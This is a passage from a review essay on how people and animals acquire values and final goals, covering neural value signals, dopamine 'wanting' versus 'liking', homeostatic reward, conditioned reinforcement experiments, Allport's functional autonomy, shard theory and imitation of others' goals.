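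Padoa-Schioppa (2015), in *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, replied that the rule covers far fewer choices than claimed. Flavours, unlike chances and prizes, don't come as numbers, so nobody can say by what percentage apple exceeds orange without first saying how much the chooser likes each. The rule also fails when an option has a price. For example, if one lottery ticket costs $1 and gives a 50% chance of $10, and another costs $3 and gives an 80% chance, the tickets are worth $4 and $5 on average after subtracting the price. But the prices differ by 100% of their average and the chances by only 46%, so someone following the rule would go by price and buy the $1 ticket, which is worth less.

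The reply succeeds against the broad claim. Piantadosi and Hayden could say that their rule needs only an exchange rate between flavours, such as three drops of grape for one of apple, not a value for each whole offer. But if the exchange rates for apple, grape and orange are consistent with one another, they amount to a common scale for juice.

Walasek and Brown also start from the difficulty of comparing unlike goods. Padoa-Schioppa thinks that people can do this only by computing a value for each good, but Walasek and Brown think that people often have no such value and choose by whichever standard matters at the time, which they call a covering value. A thirsty person takes a sorbet over a bag of fries and a hungry person takes the fries, and neither has to measure hunger against thirst. Walasek and Brown also cite evidence that what people pay to relieve pain depends heavily on how much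 money they have available, which would be surprising if pain and money each had a fixed place on one scale. A defender of the single scale could answer that a dollar matters less to someone who has more of them.

The juice experiments can't settle this disagreement. Two juices plausibly fall under the same covering value, so even a sceptic could expect a common scale for them. Money and faces are less alike, and scans show one region responding to both, but a region could do that without representing their value in the same unit. Walasek and Brown describe a study that provides better evidence, in which activity tracked the rate at which people traded money against attractive faces.

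### A circuit that learns values

In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026) trained simulated networks of 256 neurons to choose between goods that varied in type, amount and probability. Four-fifths of the neurons excited other neurons, and the rest inhibited them. The networks received only the amounts and probabilities, and had to learn from rewards how much each type was worth.

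All 20 networks that learned the full set of tasks developed cells resembling those in monkeys. The networks stored the relative value of the goods in the strength of the connections that carried information into the circuit. Connections within the circuit then produced the choice. Neurons favouring one good excited inhibitory neurons, which suppressed the neurons favouring the other good, until one group dominated. When the researchers removed these internal connections, the networks could no longer choose but still carried information about value.

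The model weakens two of Hayden and Niv's arguments. They see a warning sign in neurons that fire less as value rises, but in the model such neurons arose from the competition between options, and silencing them made choices worse. Networks trained without amount and probability varying together could also handle new combinations of the two, which would not have been possible if their neurons had responded only to familiar offers.

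But Battista and colleagues set the values in advance, multiplying a good's worth by its amount and probability, and rewarded the networks accordingly. A network that learns to maximise a quantity will probably come to track it. The model therefore shows how a brain could store and compare values, but not whether human brains do so when people choose between jobs, friendships or holidays. Battista and colleagues also accept that lesion studies suggest the orbitofrontal cortex and a neighbouring region have different roles, and they don't assume that the brain holds value in one place.

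The brain probably places some goods on a common scale, at least when it has to make many similar choices between them. This would support the claim that people store something like utilities, but it would be weak evidence about their final goals. Most people want money as a means to other things, so a brain signal that tracks its value isn't necessarily tracking a final goal. A person's brain might respond in the same way to £50 and to an evening with her children, and the response would not show which of them she wants for its own sake.

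### How reward trains behaviour

Learning researchers often describe reward in terms of a prediction error, which is the difference between the reward someone gets and the reward she expected. Suppose a woman expects a loaf from a new bakery to be worth 4, and it turns out to be worth 10. If she moves her estimate halfway towards what she found, then

prediction error = 10 − 4 = 6

new estimate = 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7.

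If the next loaf is just as good, the error is 3 and her estimate rises to 8.5. After enough loaves the error is close to zero, although the bread is as good as ever. Many neuroscientists think that dopamine, a chemical some brain cells use to signal to others, carries something like this error. One reason is that dopamine neurons often respond more to a cue that predicts a reward than to the reward itself.

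The woman wants bread, and the prediction error changes her expectations. It would be strange to say that she is trying to get prediction errors, because then she should forget how good the bread is before each visit.

Reward can produce behaviour that doesn't aim at reward, though a defender of reward maximisation would say that she is after the 10 and not the 6. Hayden and Niv describe a learning method with an actor and a critic. The critic predicts how much reward is coming in a situation and calculates the error in its prediction. The actor becomes more likely to repeat actions followed by a positive error and less likely to repeat those followed by a negative one. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0 for the four actions, so that it always chooses the third. That choice yields the most juice available, but the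 strengths don't show how much juice any action yields, or that the fourth is just as good as the third.

People sometimes choose as if they had learned in this way. In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, participants learned which of two options won more often, and separately which of two others lost less often. They then chose between the worse option from the first pair and the better option from the second. They tended to choose the one that sometimes lost, presumably because they were used to choosing it.

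Under reasonable conditions, actor-critic learning settles on the behaviour that brings the most reward. Someone whose surroundings have stayed the same for long enough can therefore be accurately described as acting as if she maximises reward. It doesn't follow that she wants reward. If parents praise a boy for sharing his toys, the same history of rewards could lead him to care about the other children, to care about praise, or to share out of habit.

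### Wanting and liking

In the 1980s, the dominant theory was that dopamine produced pleasure, and researchers abandoned it only gradually. If the theory were right, the same signal could make things enjoyable and make animals pursue them, so reward would be a single thing. Kent Berridge believed the theory until his own experiments contradicted it.

Researchers have measured pleasure by facial expression, since human babies, apes and rats all lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes experiments that destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats never again ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord, but they still licked their lips as usual when sugar solution was in their mouths. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system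 instead, rats pursued food harder but showed no sign of enjoying it more.

After researchers made the taste of sugar a sign of sickness, the rats without dopamine began to gape at it. Their expressions changed with what they had learned, which suggests that lip-licking is not only a reflex. In people, Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine, yet patients gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they were apathetic about getting them.

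Berridge calls the enjoyment "liking" and the dopamine-driven pull "wanting". The quotation marks distinguish this pull from ordinary wanting, which involves a conscious idea of what one is after. Addiction can separate all three. A man may sincerely want to give up a drug and no longer expect to enjoy it, yet feel a powerful urge when he passes the place where he used to buy it. Robinson and Berridge propose that this happens because repeated use makes the "wanting" system of some vulnerable people react more strongly to reminders of the drug, for months or years, without making the drug more pleasant.

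Some "wanting" may not reach awareness. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too weak to feel. They insisted that both buttons gave them nothing, but they pressed the cocaine button more. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes a study in which thirsty people were shown smiling faces too briefly to notice. They then poured and drank more of a fruit drink than people shown neutral faces, though their mood ratings didn't change.

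Edmund Rolls argues against separating wanting a reward from enjoying it. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, he proposes that genes specify certain rewards as goals, and that this makes animals both work for those rewards and feel something when they get them. This would be a simple arrangement, and it explains why people mostly enjoy what they pursue. It is harder to reconcile with the finding that some rats enjoy sugar but will not cross a cage to get it.

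These findings are strong evidence against the idea that pleasure and motivation are the same quantity in the brain. They are weaker evidence against the hedonist view that people ultimately want only pleasure. A hedonist can say that an addict's urge is not a goal, since the addict would be glad to lose it.

Pleasure may also teach animals what is worth pursuing. Rigoli describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then fed some of them until they were full and let both groups press the lever without delivering any food. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. They stopped only after the lever had delivered food again for a few trials. They had never eaten this food on a full stomach and had to try it to find out that it was no longer worth the effort. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, who developed this line of research,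 think that enjoying a food, or failing to, changes the value an animal places on it.

If they are right, pleasure helps to explain why a person wants bread, but this doesn't make bread a means to pleasure. She may have come to want bread because she enjoyed it, and now want it without aiming at pleasure. The cocaine users' behaviour suggests that pleasure can't be the only way people learn what to want, since they kept pressing for the weak dose without any pleasure they could report.

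### What people want without learning to

People do not have to learn to value or avoid some outcomes, which Rigoli calls innate incentives. Scholars agree that these include food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain, all of which directly affect survival or reproduction. Psychologists have proposed many more. Abraham Maslow's hierarchy includes safety, love, esteem, beauty and the fulfilment of one's talents, and Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's shorter list consists of competence, relatedness and autonomy.

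Rigoli judges that the evidence supports at least two additions to basic bodily needs, namely social contact and curiosity. In every culture researchers have studied, very young children try to bond with adults, pay attention to things together with them and help them. Very young children also often pursue what is new or surprising when it brings them no other benefit.

The reason a goal exists can be quite different from a person's reason for pursuing it. Curiosity is a good example because it is obviously useful. Castelfranchi (2016) argues in *In search of a principled theory of the ‘value’ of knowledge* that people want knowledge for its own sake, although its function is instrumental. Evolution favoured curious ancestors because knowledge helped them do other things, but a toddler emptying a cupboard has no plan to use what they learn.

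Innate incentives can vary in strength. Some people like sweet things far more than others do, and chronic pain or repeated drug use can change how strongly someone responds. People also come to want things that once didn't interest them, such as money or applause, and many of those wants develop from innate ones.

### Drives with a set point

Food is a reward to a hungry person and can be a punishment to someone who has just eaten too much. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) explain this with a model in which the body has a set point, or ideal level, for quantities such as blood sugar, temperature and water. In this model, an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to its set points.

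In a simple version of their theory with only one quantity, the drive is the squared distance from the set point:

drive = (set point − current state)²

reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose the set point is 10, the current state is 4, and each meal adds 3.

| Meal | State before | State after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 7 | 36 | 9 | 27 |
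| Second | 7 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Third | 10 | 13 | 0 | 9 | −9 |

The three meals are identical, but the first is worth three times as much as the second, and the third makes things worse. A reward function can capture this only if the number it gives each meal depends on how hungry the eater is.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking reward and keeping the body stable are equivalent, provided that later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Without that condition, an animal would have no reason to avoid starving itself before eating. If its state fell from 4 to 0 and then rose to 10, it would lose 64 and gain 100, for a total reward of 36, the same as if it had eaten at once. But if a reward one step later counts for only 90% as much, starving first yields −64 + 90 = 26, while eating at once still yields 36.

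The theory also explains why animals respond to a disturbance before it happens. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. When researchers gave a signal before each daily injection, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day they gave the signal without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animal learned to do the same, because warming up early kept it closer to its set point.

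Berridge is wary of theories of this type because psychologists once explained motivation as the reduction of unpleasant drives, then largely replaced that idea with the view that attractive things pull people towards them. People who are full still eat dessert, which is an obvious difficulty for these theories. Keramati and Gutkin answer that the body has to estimate from taste how much good a food will do, and very tasty food can make it overestimate. That may explain some overeating, but their theory concerns bodily needs. It doesn't clearly extend to the value people place on beauty or justice, for which nobody has found a set point.

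Where the theory does apply, it describes an unusual kind of final goal. A person who is cold wants to be warm, perhaps for no further reason, but she doesn't want to be as hot as possible. Utility models can easily accommodate this with a function that peaks at the set point, and Keramati and Gutkin treat their animals as maximising closeness to a balance. Once a person is fed, warm and rested, those drives give her nothing more to pursue until she is hungry, cold or tired again.

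### Rewards that depend on the current goal

Finishing a crossword feels rewarding, though it brings no set point any closer. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, suggest that people get a reward from reaching whatever goal they currently hold, in addition to any reward from the outcome itself:

reward = ω × (1 if she reached her goal, 0 if not) + (1 − ω) × outcome

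The number ω, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to the goal. Suppose she weights the goal and the outcome equally, and her goal is to pick the best option available. Suppose also that 50 points count as an outcome of 0.5. If 50 points is the best she could have got, her reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If she could have got more, her reward is 0.25.

This might explain some odd choices in earlier experiments. In one, Bavard and colleagues had 800 people learn about options in pairs and then choose between options from different pairs. One option paid 10 points a quarter of the time and had been the worse of its pair. Another paid 1 point three-quarters of the time and had been the better of its pair. The first was worth more on average (2.5 points versus 0.75), but people chose it only 42% of the time.

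A rival explanation is that people rescale each outcome to fit the range they have seen in that setting, so 1 point feels large where 1 is the most anyone can get. Molinaro and Collins designed an experiment to separate the two ideas. Fifty people learned about two sets of three symbols, which paid about 14, 50 and 86 points in each set. Participants saw what every available symbol paid, including those they hadn't chosen. Sometimes all three symbols in a set appeared together, and sometimes only two did. In these pairs, the middle symbol of the first set always appeared with the worst symbol in its set, and the middle symbol of the second set with the best in its set.

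Both middle symbols paid 50 points on average, and both sets had the same range, so rescaling would make them equally attractive. But the first was often the best choice on the screen, while the second never was. When participants later chose between the two, they took the first 76% of the time. They also rated the first at about 56 points on average and the second at about 39. Molinaro and Collins repeated the experiment with 55 new participants and got the same pattern.

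The rival view might still hold if participants treated each pair of symbols as a separate setting with its own range. Molinaro and Collins tried to prevent this in a further experiment by leaving the third symbol and its points on the screen even when participants could not choose it. Participants still preferred the first middle symbol.

The researchers assumed that everyone wanted to pick the best available symbol and did not measure people's goals directly. They acknowledge that some participants may also have wanted to finish quickly or to click on the prettier shapes. The points also mattered in their own right, since the average weight on the goal was 0.46. But to the extent that reaching a goal creates the reward, reward can't explain the goal. Someone trying to get every symbol right and someone trying to finish quickly would find different outcomes rewarding, so an observer would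 have to know each person's goal before working out what that person was maximising.

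## How does something wanted as a means come to be wanted for itself?

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) argued that a motive can outlive the need it grew from. Many psychologists of the 1930s traced learned wants, such as wanting to play the cello, to a few innate ones, which they thought still supplied all the force. In Allport's example, a sailor first goes to sea to earn a living. Years later he is a wealthy banker, and he longs for the sea more than ever. The need to earn a living explains how he came to love the sea, but it no longer sustains that love.

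Allport called this functional autonomy and thought it was very common. A musician who first practised because somebody sneered at his playing now loves his instrument more than anything. A workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work loses him money. A student picks a subject because the class meets at a convenient hour and stays absorbed in it for life.

His most detailed example is a mother who did not want her child. At first she looks after him because she fears the law and her neighbours' opinion, and perhaps hopes he will support her in old age. With practice she comes to love him. He grows up to be a criminal who drains her savings, and the neighbours now criticise her for indulging him, but she sticks by him. Each of her original reasons has either disappeared or become a reason to stop supporting him, so this comes close to a devaluation test.

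These are stories rather than experiments, and most of them have other explanations. The banker may miss being young. Stigler and Becker could say that his tastes never changed, only his skill at enjoying the sea. The mother may have bonded with her child through an innate tendency that was slow to appear.

William McDougall, who traced all motives to instincts, had a different objection. If practice turns a means into a motive, the most practised skills should be the most compelling, yet hardly anyone gets dressed for its own sake. Allport agreed and narrowed his claim to skills that a person is still mastering. A toddler walks for the sake of walking and a learner driver is eager to drive, until the skill becomes automatic. Allport thought art, science and love keep motivating people because no one ever perfects them. The narrower claim fits learners well, but it doesn't fit one of his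 own examples, the miser, who has nothing left to master about hoarding money.

### Habits that look like wants

Allport also cited rats that learned a task when hungry and often kept performing it when full, and workers who kept up a faster pace after their employer withdrew the bonuses that had prompted it. Both could be habits. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) describes a habit as an action that a situation triggers because reward has followed it there before. A goal-directed action depends on its outcome and what that outcome is worth. A woman who finds herself driving to the office on a Saturday is acting out of habit, even though she doesn't want to be there.

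An animal can keep working for something out of habit after it has stopped wanting it. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* describes rats that had learned to press a lever for food before researchers made the food sickening. When the rats were allowed to press again, with no food delivered, they pressed as much as other rats but visited the food tray less, evidently because they had lost interest in the food.

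Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, found that rats that had just eaten their fill of a food pressed less for it if they had trained for eight days, but not if they had trained for two or for sixteen. In this study, then, the action did not simply begin as a means and become a habit with practice. An animal's persistence in an old action is therefore poor evidence that it wants anything. A better test is whether it will learn a new action to get the thing in question.

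### Working for a cue

Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement*, ran a test of this kind, and Rigoli makes it central to the case that animals acquire new ends. It had three stages:

1. The rats repeatedly saw a visual cue and then got sugar dissolved in water.
2. The researchers gave them the sugar together with a chemical that made them sick, so that it lost its appeal.
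3. The rats got a lever that produced the cue but no sugar.

They pressed it repeatedly, even though they no longer had any use for the sugar. Pressing was new to them, so it wasn't an old habit. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become an acquired incentive, something they sought for itself. Psychologists call a cue a conditioned reinforcer if it can teach an animal a new action in this way.

*Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations* (Burke, Franz and colleagues, 2007) reported the same result in 11 rats. Some of the rats ate flavoured sugar pellets in their home cages and were then made ill, until they refused the pellets. The others ate the pellets and were made ill on different days. Every rat could then press a lever or pull a chain. One action produced, for one second, the cue that had signalled pellets, and the other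 produced a control cue. The rats worked harder for the pellet cue, and disgust at the pellets made no detectable difference. But with so few rats, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

The learning rule from the bakery example shows how this could happen. If the food is worth 8, the value stored for the cue rises from 0 to 4, then to 6, then to 7. Illness then makes the food disgusting, but the cue's stored value stays at 7 because the rat has not yet experienced the cue and the disgusting food together. A rat that relied on the stored value would still press the lever, while a rat that worked out where the cue led would not.

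The same rule implies that the cue will lose its value if it keeps appearing with nothing after it, falling from 7 to 3.5 and then to 1.75. Rigoli reports that acquired incentives do fade like this. An animal can still want such a thing for itself, even if only for a week. But the fading distinguishes these incentives from the banker's love of the sea, which Allport supposed would grow stronger once he no longer needed the sea for a living.

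### What the test rules out

The devaluation test shows that the rats were not after that particular food, but they might still have been after something else. Burke and colleagues describe the value stored in the cue as general affect, a good feeling not tied to a specific outcome. A hedonist could therefore say that the rats pressed the lever because the cue made them feel good, which would make the cue a means to pleasure. Someone persuaded by Robinson and Berridge could answer that the cue may attract rats without giving them any pleasure. We can't tell which explanation is right from the lever pressing, because a rat would press in either case.

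Animals might also work for a cue because it is informative. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* contrasts this idea with the view that the cue has taken on some of the food's value. Even food may partly act as a signal. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* describes pigeons that learned to move to a different place when that was the only way to get their next reward. If reward simply strengthened whatever a bird had just done, the pigeons would have stayed where they were. Children behaved similarly in a later study.

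Parkinson's result is harder to explain this way, because information about sugar is of little use to a rat that avoids sugar, except perhaps as a warning. If the rats just wanted to know what was coming, they still wanted something other than food, but curiosity is probably innate, so it would not be an acquired end.

The second half of Burke's study shows that a cue can work as a means too. The researchers taught five rats that one cue predicted pellets of one flavour, such as grape. They then presented that cue together with a new one, followed by pellets of a different flavour that rats like equally well, such as banana. Because the rats already expected food that was just as good, the new cue could teach them only that the flavour would be banana. The rats worked as hard for this cue as for an ordinary one. An ordinary cue may well attract an animal both for itself and as a means, just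 as the father in the first section wants his child to do well both for the child's sake and so that he can sleep.

### When a cue takes on value

Knowing that a sound leads to food does not seem to be enough to make a rat work to hear it. In Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum's *Preconditioned cues have no value*, 22 rats heard one sound followed by another, 12 times. Over the next four days, the second sound came before sugar pellets. When the rats later heard the first sound, they went to look for food, which showed that they had worked out the connection. But they would not press a lever to hear the first sound, though they readily pressed one to hear the second.

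The researchers reversed the order of training for another 15 rats. These rats learned that the second sound meant sugar, and only then heard the first sound come before it. They pressed for both sounds about equally. Both groups had heard the same pairings and could draw the same conclusion about food, but only the second group had heard the first sound come before something they already valued. In this procedure at least, a cue became attractive by occurring with something good, not because the rats could infer that it would lead to something good. People clearly do pursue things because of inference alone, as when they buy penicillin. If Sharpe and colleagues' result carries over to people, buying penicillin for that reason won't by itself make them fond of it.

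Rigoli describes an experiment by Robert Rescorla that added a second cue. Animals first learned that a visual cue meant food, and then, with no food given, that a tone meant the visual cue. When Rescorla then made the food unattractive, the animals stopped reacting to the visual cue but kept reacting to the tone. It is as if someone lost interest in a band but still felt excited when passing the shop that used to sell its tickets.

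Rigoli notes that nobody has yet spoiled the food and then tested whether animals will work for the more distant cue. Rescorla's animals reacted to the tone but did not have to work for it, and Sharpe's rats worked for a cue of the same kind while their food was still good.

Repetition may not make a cue independent of its original reward either. The psychologist Peter Holland found that even after long training, rats reacted less to a food signal once the food had made them sick. Allport expected motives to become independent of their source as a person matures, but in these rats, at least, the response to the signal still depended on the food after long practice.

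The same training can produce a strong want in one animal and a weak one in another. King, Tripi and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity to food and cocaine cues are independent traits*, trained 1,528 rats with a lever that appeared for eight seconds before food arrived. Pressing the lever did nothing, but some rats went to it and played with it while others waited at the food cup. Later the rats could make the lever appear by poking their noses into a hole. On average every type of rat did this, but those that had played with the lever did it much more. King and colleagues did not spoil the food, so the study doesn't show whether the rats wanted the lever for itself, but it suggests that people with similar upbringings could acquire quite different wants.

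### Learning to want food

Even the value of food is partly learned. The previous section described rats that had to eat a food on a full stomach before they learned that it was no longer worth pressing for. Rats also have to learn that a food is worth more when they are hungry. *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 study by Bernard Balleine in which rats that weren't hungry learned to press a lever for a food they had never eaten before. When they later became hungry, they pressed no more than rats that had just been fed. Only rats that had eaten the new food while hungry pressed more for it. Researchers call it incentive learning when an animal finds out by experience what something is worth to it in a given bodily state.

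Young animals have even more to learn. Burton and Balleine report that when young rats first go without food, they eat much less than they need, and only gradually learn to eat more. Rat pups that have never eaten while hungry don't look for food when they are hungry, and thirsty pups have to learn about water in the same way. Burton and Balleine think the brain starts with systems that detect nutrients and fluids, and animals learn to connect particular tastes, sights and smells with them.

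This makes innate and acquired ends harder to distinguish. If a rat has to learn to want food, the innate part may be only a response to nutrients it has already eaten. And if pellets become an end through learning, it is less surprising that a light or a sound can too.

### Money, manners and other human cases

The evidence about people is much more limited. Rigoli cites a gambling experiment in which people avoided options whose payouts came with a cue that had earlier accompanied something unpleasant. They lost nothing by seeing the cue, so they seem to have come to avoid it for itself. But the experimenters did not test whether people would still avoid the cue once they no longer found the original experience unpleasant.

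Money is the usual example. B. F. Skinner, the behaviourist, thought that money, praise and good grades become especially attractive because they go together with many different rewards. According to Rigoli, experiments have given this idea modest support at best. Rigoli has suggested instead that money's appeal depends on how many settings it works in. Someone who shops in several towns would then value it more than someone who uses one market, but nobody has tested this systematically.

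Parkinson's experiment would be hard to run with money, because the experimenter would have to make everything that money buys worthless to a person and then see whether she would still work for coins. A rich woman who keeps saving may want security or the respect of other rich people, or she may be saving out of habit. So the miser is a plausible but unproven example of someone with an acquired final goal.

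People might have evolved to acquire ends because they can't work out everything their actions will lead to. In chess, nobody can trace every move through to checkmate, so players aim to win a piece or control the centre. Rigoli suggests that acquired incentives serve the same purpose in life, which is close to Yudkowsky's point that treating money as good saves calculation. The drawback is that a person may go on wanting money when it no longer helps them get anything else they want.

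Abstract ends are harder to explain, because an experimenter can't show "respecting tradition" on a screen before giving a sugar reward. Rigoli imagines someone whose family approves when he attends religious services, wears traditional clothes and defers to his parents. He comes to value all three. His brain then identifies respecting tradition as what they have in common, and he goes on to pursue it in situations his family never thought about. Rigoli calls this speculative. If it's right, the same upbringing could have led him to value obedience or belonging, which would fit those three activities just as well.

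### Shard theory

The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner have tried to explain how rewards could build up a whole set of human values from what they call shards. A shard is an influence on a person's decisions that past rewards have strengthened and that becomes active only in certain situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, so the person's brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit or to tell a joke. After enough smiles, the person has a lasting inclination to do friendly things in similar situations.

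*Shard Theory – Is It True for Humans?* retells another of their examples, about a baby who likes juice. The first juice reaches her mouth more or less by luck. The taste is rewarding, and her brain reinforces whatever she was doing just before, such as grabbing at the pouch in front of her. Next time she sees a pouch, she grabs it. Later she learns to crawl towards pouches that are out of reach. As she gets to know the house, she starts going to the kitchen just because she thinks of a pouch there. A few years later, she can want juice that doesn't exist yet and ask her father to put it on the shopping list.

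On this account she wants juice, not reward. If people maximised reward, juice would be only a means.

The theory also doesn't need a special step that turns a means into an end. According to *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, the brain can't tell exactly which thoughts and actions earned a reward, so it may strengthen nearly everything going on in the previous half minute. Random twitches get strengthened too, but they lead to further rewards only by chance, so they are seldom strengthened much more. Things that reliably come before juice, such as the kitchen or the sound of the fridge, can become attractive alongside it. Sharpe's rats fit this account quite well, because they would work only for sounds that had come before something they already valued.

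*Shard Theory* argues that people's avoidance of heroin makes no sense if they are maximising reward, since heroin is extremely rewarding. That is too quick. Someone who wanted as much reward as possible over a lifetime would have good reason to avoid addiction. A second example is better. A student turns down a place at a top-ranked law school because he dislikes his own selfish streak and expects that studying there would make it worse. If he were after reward as such, he shouldn't care whether he got it as a selfish man or a generous one. If he has several separate wants, the ones that would lose out have an obvious reason to count against going. (He could also want, as a single fixed goal, to be generous, so the example doesn't refute every utility model.)

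All this is at best suggestive evidence about people. Shard theory mostly explains facts that were already known, and *Shard Theory* itself says that the attempt will probably not work out. It also says the theory can't yet explain how adults get better at learning from their mistakes, or how they can realise years later, without any new reward or punishment, that something they did was wrong. Simple reward circuits could not connect that realisation to the old action. One commenter on *Shard Theory – Is It True for Humans?* thought the theory was right about very basic learning systems but wondered whether larger ones might develop higher-level goals.

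The theory also assumes that genes determine little of this. Pope said on the podcast AXRP that the genome lays out the structure of the cortex at birth but stores little information there about behaviour. Findings that some biases are heritable count against that assumption.

### Is there anything special about final goals?

If strategies keep turning into wants, perhaps final goals are just the wants that came first. The genes for chlorophyll in plants are a similar case. They hardly ever change, because they appeared early and so many other genes have adapted to depend on them that nothing could easily replace them. A biologist could predict fairly well how the other genes evolve by treating the chlorophyll genes as the plant's purpose and the rest as means of passing them on, even though evolution doesn't favor chlorophyll for its own sake.

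A person's goals might have grown in similar layers. She starts with a few early wants and finds ways to satisfy them. Some of those ways become wants in their own right, and she finds ways to satisfy them too. We would describe her by saying which goals override which others and how hard each would be to dislodge, without needing to say which were final.

This account may explain how some goals arise, but it can't explain all of them. Many people work at the same job for forty years without coming to love it, even though few things serve their other goals so reliably. Other people go skating only because a friend has a spare ticket, and love it from the first afternoon. A defender of the comparison with genes can reply that only some strategies turn into wants, but the comparison gives no way to identify which ones.

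The bigger difficulty is that only some goals depend on a belief. One man eats spinach because he thinks it is healthy, and another because he likes it. If both learn that it has no effect on health, only the second still has his reason to eat it. The two men differ in what supports the goal now, even if both have eaten spinach since they were four and find it equally hard to give up. This is close to Allport's own position that a motive's history and its present force are separate matters, so a goal that began as a means can be final today.

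### Putting the wants in order

A mind made only of shards would change slowly, as old rewards wore off and new ones took hold. People can change much faster. A woman who has enjoyed pork for thirty years may read an argument against eating it and give it up the next day. One way to extend shard theory is to add a planner, a general ability to look for actions that would satisfy all of a person's wants, weighted by their strength. Since the planner can use anything she knows, a good argument can immediately change what she does, even if the smell of bacon still tempts her as much as before.

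This gives defenders of utility functions a better argument than the idea that people are born with one. Someone who weighs all her wants together acts roughly like a utility maximiser. *Shard Theory* similarly claims that a full ranking of possible worlds is far too big for a brain to hold, and that shards may be the compressed form that fits. If a person could settle every conflict between her shards perfectly, she would behave much as if she were maximising one blended function. People who don't manage this look more like a drinker who carefully avoids bars for weeks, then walks past one and goes on a binge.

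But many wants can't simply be added up, because they developed in particular situations and may imply nothing about other situations. Pope points out that people also endorse some of their tendencies more than others. Someone who plans to remain a good person may not care whether she remains better at one programming language than another. So before the planner can weigh her wants, she has to decide which of them count and what they imply in situations she has never faced.

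A woman who has always given money to her home town moves to a city and has to decide where to give. She could keep giving to the old town, give to her new neighbours, or give to whichever place is poorer, and each would be a reasonable continuation of what she did before. If she follows one of these rules consistently for the rest of her life, an economist could fit a utility function to her donations. But before she moved, there may have been no fact about which of the three possible utility functions was hers.

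## How do people take on values from others, and how much do values change?

The rats in the conditioning experiments worked for a light because they had seen it come before sugar. People can also come to want things that have never brought them anything good, apparently because other people want them. A girl may want a certain brand of trainers before she has ever worn a pair. She may want them only as a means to her friends' approval, but if she would still treasure them alone on a desert island, she has taken on a new final goal from her friends.

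### Working for a plastic disc

Greer and Singer-Dudek (2008), in *The Emergence of Conditioned Reinforcement from Observation*, tested whether watching others could make a worthless object attractive. Six children aged three to five did tasks in which a correct answer earned either a favourite food or a small plastic disc (one child got a piece of string instead). At first, the disc did not improve their performance. Each child then watched other children receive discs while working. The child could see the discs arrive but not what the others did to get them. Afterwards, the children did better at tasks when correct answers earned them a disc.

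Rigoli uses the term "imitative incentive learning" for cases in which a person works out what someone else is after and starts to want it too. For example, a boy may come to want football stickers just because his sister collects them. This differs from vicarious conditioning, in which a person comes to like a cue after seeing it lead to something good for somebody else. The boy may, for instance, come to like the tune of an ice cream van after seeing his sister get ice cream when it plays.

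Vicarious conditioning seems to happen. In a 1976 experiment, children who had watched others see a cue and then get a reward later acted to produce the cue, even when no reward followed. But nobody has made the reward unappealing and repeated the test, as Parkinson and colleagues did with rats, so the children may have wanted the cue only as a sign of the reward.

Evidence of people taking on others' goals is hard to interpret too. Rigoli describes an experiment in which people chose between a small reward soon and a larger one later, first for themselves and then for a partner, who told them after each choice what he would have preferred. When they chose for themselves again, their choices were closer to the partner's preferences. They may have taken on his patience or impatience, but his feedback may also have rewarded them for choosing his way. In another experiment, reading about someone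 trying to earn money made people pursue money more, but only if they already cared about it. The story probably reminded them of an existing goal rather than creating a new one.

Rigoli considers the disc experiment and others like it the best evidence so far, because the children had never seen the disc lead to anything else. Still, a child might have assumed that the discs were useful, or wanted them because she wasn't allowed to have them. *Peer presence and the emergence of conditioned reinforcement from observation* tested the second possibility with three preschoolers. The experimenters put strings or toothpicks in a cup beside each child and didn't let the child have any. Being denied the objects made them attractive when another child was sitting behind the cup, but not when the chair was empty.

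So the other child's presence mattered. But the preschoolers may have wanted the strings in order to keep up with that child, which could be an innate social desire. A stricter test would check whether they still worked for strings when no other child had any or would ever find out.

### Whom people copy

Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, report that people are more likely to imitate someone who is similar to them, skilled at the task or high in status, and that children are especially likely to imitate someone who means to teach them. They conjecture that people take on goals from the same kinds of people. This is reasonable, but studies of copying can't establish it. Someone who copies a celebrity's haircut may have come to like the haircut itself, or may just hope to be admired for it.

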